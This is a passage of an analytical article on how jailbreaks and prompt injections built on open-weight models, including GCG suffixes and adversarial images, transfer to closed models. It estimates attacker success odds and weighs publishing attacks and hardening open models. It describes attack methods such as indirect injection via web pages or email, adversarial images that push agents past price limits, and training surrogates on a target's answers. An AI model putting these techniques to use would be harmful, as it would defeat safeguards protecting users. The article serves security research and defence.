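| At least one of four suffixes | 86.6 | 46.9 | 47.9 | 2.1 | 66.0 |

Zou and colleagues suggest that the suffixes worked so well on the GPT models because Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT's answers. They also found that transfer to closed models rose during the first half of the search and then began to fall, which suggests that the suffixes were becoming too specific to the open models.

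Suffixes of this kind transfer poorly to most newer closed models. *TAO-Attack* (2026) improved the search and reached an 82% success rate on GPT-3.5 Turbo with a suffix built on Vicuna, but its success rates on GPT-4 Turbo and two Gemini models remained low. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, GCG injections built on a small Qwen model succeeded at most 7.7% of the time on the closed models tested, with the highest rate on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

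Attacks can still transfer from open to closed models. The readable jailbreaks that Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues found on gpt-oss-120B often worked on GPT-5.

### Image attacks

Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, tried the same idea with images. They altered an image until a chat model that accepts images answered harmful requests, then tested it on other models. They used more than 40 open models and no closed ones. The image always jailbroke the model they had built it on but had little or no effect on the others, even when they built it on eight models at once.

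Models with and without safety training took a similar number of steps to jailbreak, and the images transferred about equally badly from both.

The exceptions involved near-copies of the source. When two models had the same starting weights and overlapping training data, the image raised the target's harmfulness score from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% on the source. An image built on eight models very similar to the target brought the score close to its maximum in most cases, but nothing transferred if the target had gone through one additional training stage.

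*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* offers an explanation based on the adapter that many of these models use to turn an image into something the language model can process. Each model's adapter does this differently, so an altered image acts like a direct change to one particular model's internal representations. Text doesn't go through an adapter, and on 16 models from the same collection, text suffixes transferred with success rates of up to 100%, though they failed completely on some targets.

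Researchers have found some transferable image jailbreaks since the study by Schaeffer and colleagues, which never claimed they were impossible. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports transfer from a single open model to models from other families, and also tests three small commercial models. The method in *Jailbreak Connectivity* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) beat an older handmade attack by 24.69 percentage points on GPT-5.6 and 27.34 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. It learns from answers the target has already given, so it needs some access to the target.

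Making a closed model misdescribe an image is much easier. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025) reports success rates above 90% on GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Yuan, Mao and colleagues, 2026) tests such images, built on three open image encoders, on 15 models from seven companies. Its method beat the best earlier one by 12.3 percentage points on Claude Opus 4.6.

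These images can cause harm when an agent acts on what it sees, even though they don't remove the model's safeguards. *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026) used altered images to get agents past price limits. Attacks built on one open model worked on GPT-4o 13% to 16% of the time. Building them on two models together raised this to 41%, and adding two more raised it only to 45%.

### How many tries an attacker needs

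A rough estimate of the risk to a closed model takes three steps:

1. Count the attacks that work on the surrogate. A GCG run for a single task took about 1.5 hours on one H200 processor in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, so one chip can finish more than 100 runs a week, although many of them will fail.
2. Estimate the share $t$ of those attacks that also work on the closed model in a single try.
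3. Estimate how many tries the attacker gets before the provider blocks them. Let $m$ be this number or the number of attacks, whichever is smaller.

If the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success is

$$1-(1-t)^m$$

With a transfer rate of 1% and 100 tries, this is $1-0.99^{100}$, or 63%. The table applies the formula to measured rates from *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Dziemian and colleagues, and Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues.

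| Surrogate and kind of attack | Closed target | Success per try | At least one in 10 tries | At least one in 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, GCG injections | GPT-5 | under 2% | under 18% | under 87% |
| Qwen3 VL, human-written injections | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| Qwen3-4B, GCG injections for many tasks | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.7% | 55% | over 99% |
| gpt-oss-120B, jailbreaks | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15% | 80% | over 99% |
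| gpt-oss-120B, jailbreaks | GPT-5 | 70% | over 99% | over 99% |

The number of tries is hardest to estimate. A provider can ban an account that sends jailbreaks, but the attacker may open another. An indirect injection doesn't require an account, because the attacker can put the text on a web page or in an email and wait for other people's agents to read it.

The percentages for 10 and 100 tries are probably too high, because real tries are correlated. Suppose the 100 attacks are ten variants each of ten ideas, and all the variants of an idea succeed or fail together. The attacker has in effect ten independent tries, and the chance of at least one success falls from 63% to 10%. If all 100 are variants of one idea, it falls to 1%. The average number of successes is one in all three cases. Correlation makes it more likely that the attacker gets nothing, but an attacker who succeeds once can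 probably succeed again.

Results from repeated tests on the same task can be strongly correlated. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* also used an automated search directly against GPT-5 and tested the resulting injections 24 times on each task. Injections written for a single task succeeded in 4.5% of tests. If the tests had been independent, that rate would have produced at least one success on 67% of tasks, but only about 14% of tasks had one. The 24 tests were therefore equivalent to only about three independent tests, or about seven for injections designed to work on many tasks.

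Zou and colleagues' suffixes overlapped less. Three of the four worked on 34.5%, 29.1% and 24.2% of requests to GPT-4. If those three had been independent, at least one would have worked on 65% of requests, but at least one of the four worked on only 46.9%.

A provider can run the same calculation in reverse to bound the transfer rate after a series of failed attacks. By the $3/n$ rule, which comes from solving $(1-t)^n=0.05$, the true rate could still be 3% after 100 independent failures. At that rate, an attacker making another 100 tries would have a 95% chance of at least one success. To keep that chance below 1%, the provider needs a transfer rate of about 0.01%. Showing that the rate is this low would take about 30,000 independent failures in a row.

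### The 95 published attacks

Gray Swan's release of attacks from the 2026 prompt-injection competition shows how hard it is to judge whether an attack is safe to publish. Dziemian and colleagues published 95 injections that had hijacked Qwen3 VL, an open-weight model from Alibaba, but had failed on every closed model tested. Researchers can use them to test agents and defences, and Dziemian calls them "safe to publish without compromising proprietary systems".

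Each attack was replayed once on each of ten closed models. An attack with a 10% chance of beating each model would fail on all ten 35% of the time. If all 276 replayed attacks from Qwen had been like that, about 96 would have failed on all ten, close to the 95 that Gray Swan released. Those 95 attacks' failures therefore don't show that they are harmless. The $3/n$ rule doesn't apply either, because the researchers chose these attacks for having failed.

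The results for the full set of 276 attacks are better evidence, at least for the most robust model. At most one attack worked on Claude Opus 4.5, so their average success rate against it is below about 1.7%. The published attacks are a greater concern for weaker closed models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, since 45% of all the attacks in the replay worked on it. Some of the 95 could well work on Gemini 2.5 Pro with a second or third try.

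The test also provides little evidence about models it didn't include. For example, a company might sell a closed product built on Qwen, and GCG injections built on Qwen3-4B worked up to 36% of the time on Qwen3-32B, a model eight times as large. The release was never meant to protect people who run Qwen3 VL itself, since all 95 attacks had worked on it.

An attacker can also change an attack before using it. In the GCG study, one author spent up to 30 seconds rewording each request that had failed on GPT-3.5, which raised the success rate to nearly 100%. But GPT-3.5 was an easy target. The attacker that Yin and colleagues trained made no progress on a robust model as long as all its attempts failed, so attacks that never work on Opus may be a poor starting point for beating it.

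The release probably added little risk to the most robust closed models. Anyone could already download Qwen3 VL and find similar attacks, and attackers would have had no reason to publish the ones that worked.

### If the open model is hardened

An attacker with an open-weight surrogate can easily test attacks on it but can try only a few on the target. A hardened surrogate helps the attacker most under these conditions.

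In the competition, attacks found on GPT-5 worked on Opus between 1% and 5% of the time, compared with at most 0.4% for attacks found on Qwen. If a developer released an open model as robust as GPT-5, and attacks found on it transferred equally well, an attacker's chance of success in ten independent tries on Opus would rise from at most 4% to between 10% and 40%. This estimate may overstate the increase, because some scenarios were easy and participants had already tried some of the attacks elsewhere.

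No open model in the competition was highly robust. Meta trained SecAlign-70B specifically to resist injections, but participants attacked it successfully in at least 25 of the 33 scenarios that didn't require images. Attacks found on it worked on Opus no more than 10% of the time. SecAlign-70B's results therefore can't show how useful a highly robust open model would be to attackers.

*Snare* (2026) is evidence against the worry that a hardened model gives attackers a better surrogate for the original. It defends open models against suffix attacks by adding a small set of trained weights. Suffixes almost never worked when transferred between the original and adapted versions, in either direction. Results could differ for other kinds of hardening and other attacks.

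In *Safeguarding Efficacy in Large Language Models* (2025), by contrast, GCG suffixes built on Llama 2 succeeded 9% of the time on Llama 2, 15.5% on GPT-3.5 and 17% on GPT-4. An open model's resistance to an attack therefore doesn't guarantee that closed models will resist it. Some of GPT-4's 17% may not be due to the suffixes, since Zou and colleagues found that it answered 8% of harmful requests without one.

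Among image classifiers, attacks built on hardened models transferred consistently better than attacks built on unhardened ones only when the target was also hardened. Closed chat models have safety training, so the result for hardened targets may apply to them, but nobody has tested this directly. Researchers could test it by building the same number of attacks on an open model before and after hardening, and sending both sets to several closed models.

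### Other factors that change the risk

A surrogate becomes more dangerous as it becomes more like the target. Angell and colleagues improved transfer by training open models on a target's harmless answers. Zou and colleagues had seen signs of the same effect when suffixes built on Llama models trained on Claude's answers transferred better to closed models than suffixes from their other sources. A provider that watches only for harmful requests could miss an attacker collecting ordinary answers to train a surrogate.

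The risk from images may also grow. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* cites research suggesting that models represent the world more similarly as they get larger. If so, attacks that now depend on one model's internal representations could start to work on other models.

Filters around the model lower the risk. Dziemian and colleagues asked companies to turn their filters off, so the transfer rates from the competition apply to the models alone. If a filter stopped 90% of the attacks that would otherwise work, a transfer rate of 1% would fall to 0.1%. The chance of at least one success in 100 independent tries would then be 9.5% instead of 63%. But Nasr and colleagues showed that adaptive attacks can beat filters too. If the filter is itself an open model, attackers can practise on it.

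A large gap in robustness between the open and closed models also seems to help protect the closed ones, since attacks found on Qwen almost always failed on Opus. Developers of closed models can't rely on that gap lasting, because open models may become more robust. They can reduce the risk by regularly testing their models with new attacks found on the strongest open ones.

### Official positions and the case for hardening

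NIST described this route in its 2025 guidance. CAISI found that attacks did not transfer from weaker agents to more robust ones, which suggests that today's weaker open models pose a limited threat to the most robust closed ones. The threat could grow if open models catch up.

Developers have mostly responded by controlling who receives the attacks. Zou and colleagues sent their results to OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic before publishing them. After the 2026 competition, Gray Swan gave each participating developer the attacks on its own models and on open-weight models, so that it could train defences. Only CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute received the full dataset. The competition paper, whose authors include staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, calls for defences around the model, such as restricting what an agent can do and keeping untrusted text away from its decisions. It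 doesn't call for limits on open weights.

Hardening an open model still clearly benefits its users. A company that runs an open model on its own computers has no outside provider to filter inputs or ban attackers, and attackers can study the model's exact weights, so the model's own resistance matters more than it does for a closed service. In the competition's replay, Gemini 3 Pro failed about 70% less often than Qwen3 VL. An open model as robust as Gemini 3 Pro would therefore protect its users much better than Qwen3 VL does.

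The risk to closed models is less certain. Attackers can already choose from many open models, so releasing a hardened one adds to the danger only if it is a better surrogate for some target than any of them. Leaving an open model undefended would expose its users to attacks that work today, in order to avoid an increase in transfer that nobody has yet measured on closed chat models. On the current evidence, developers should harden open models before releasing them, and developers of closed models should test their own systems against attacks found on each hardened model.
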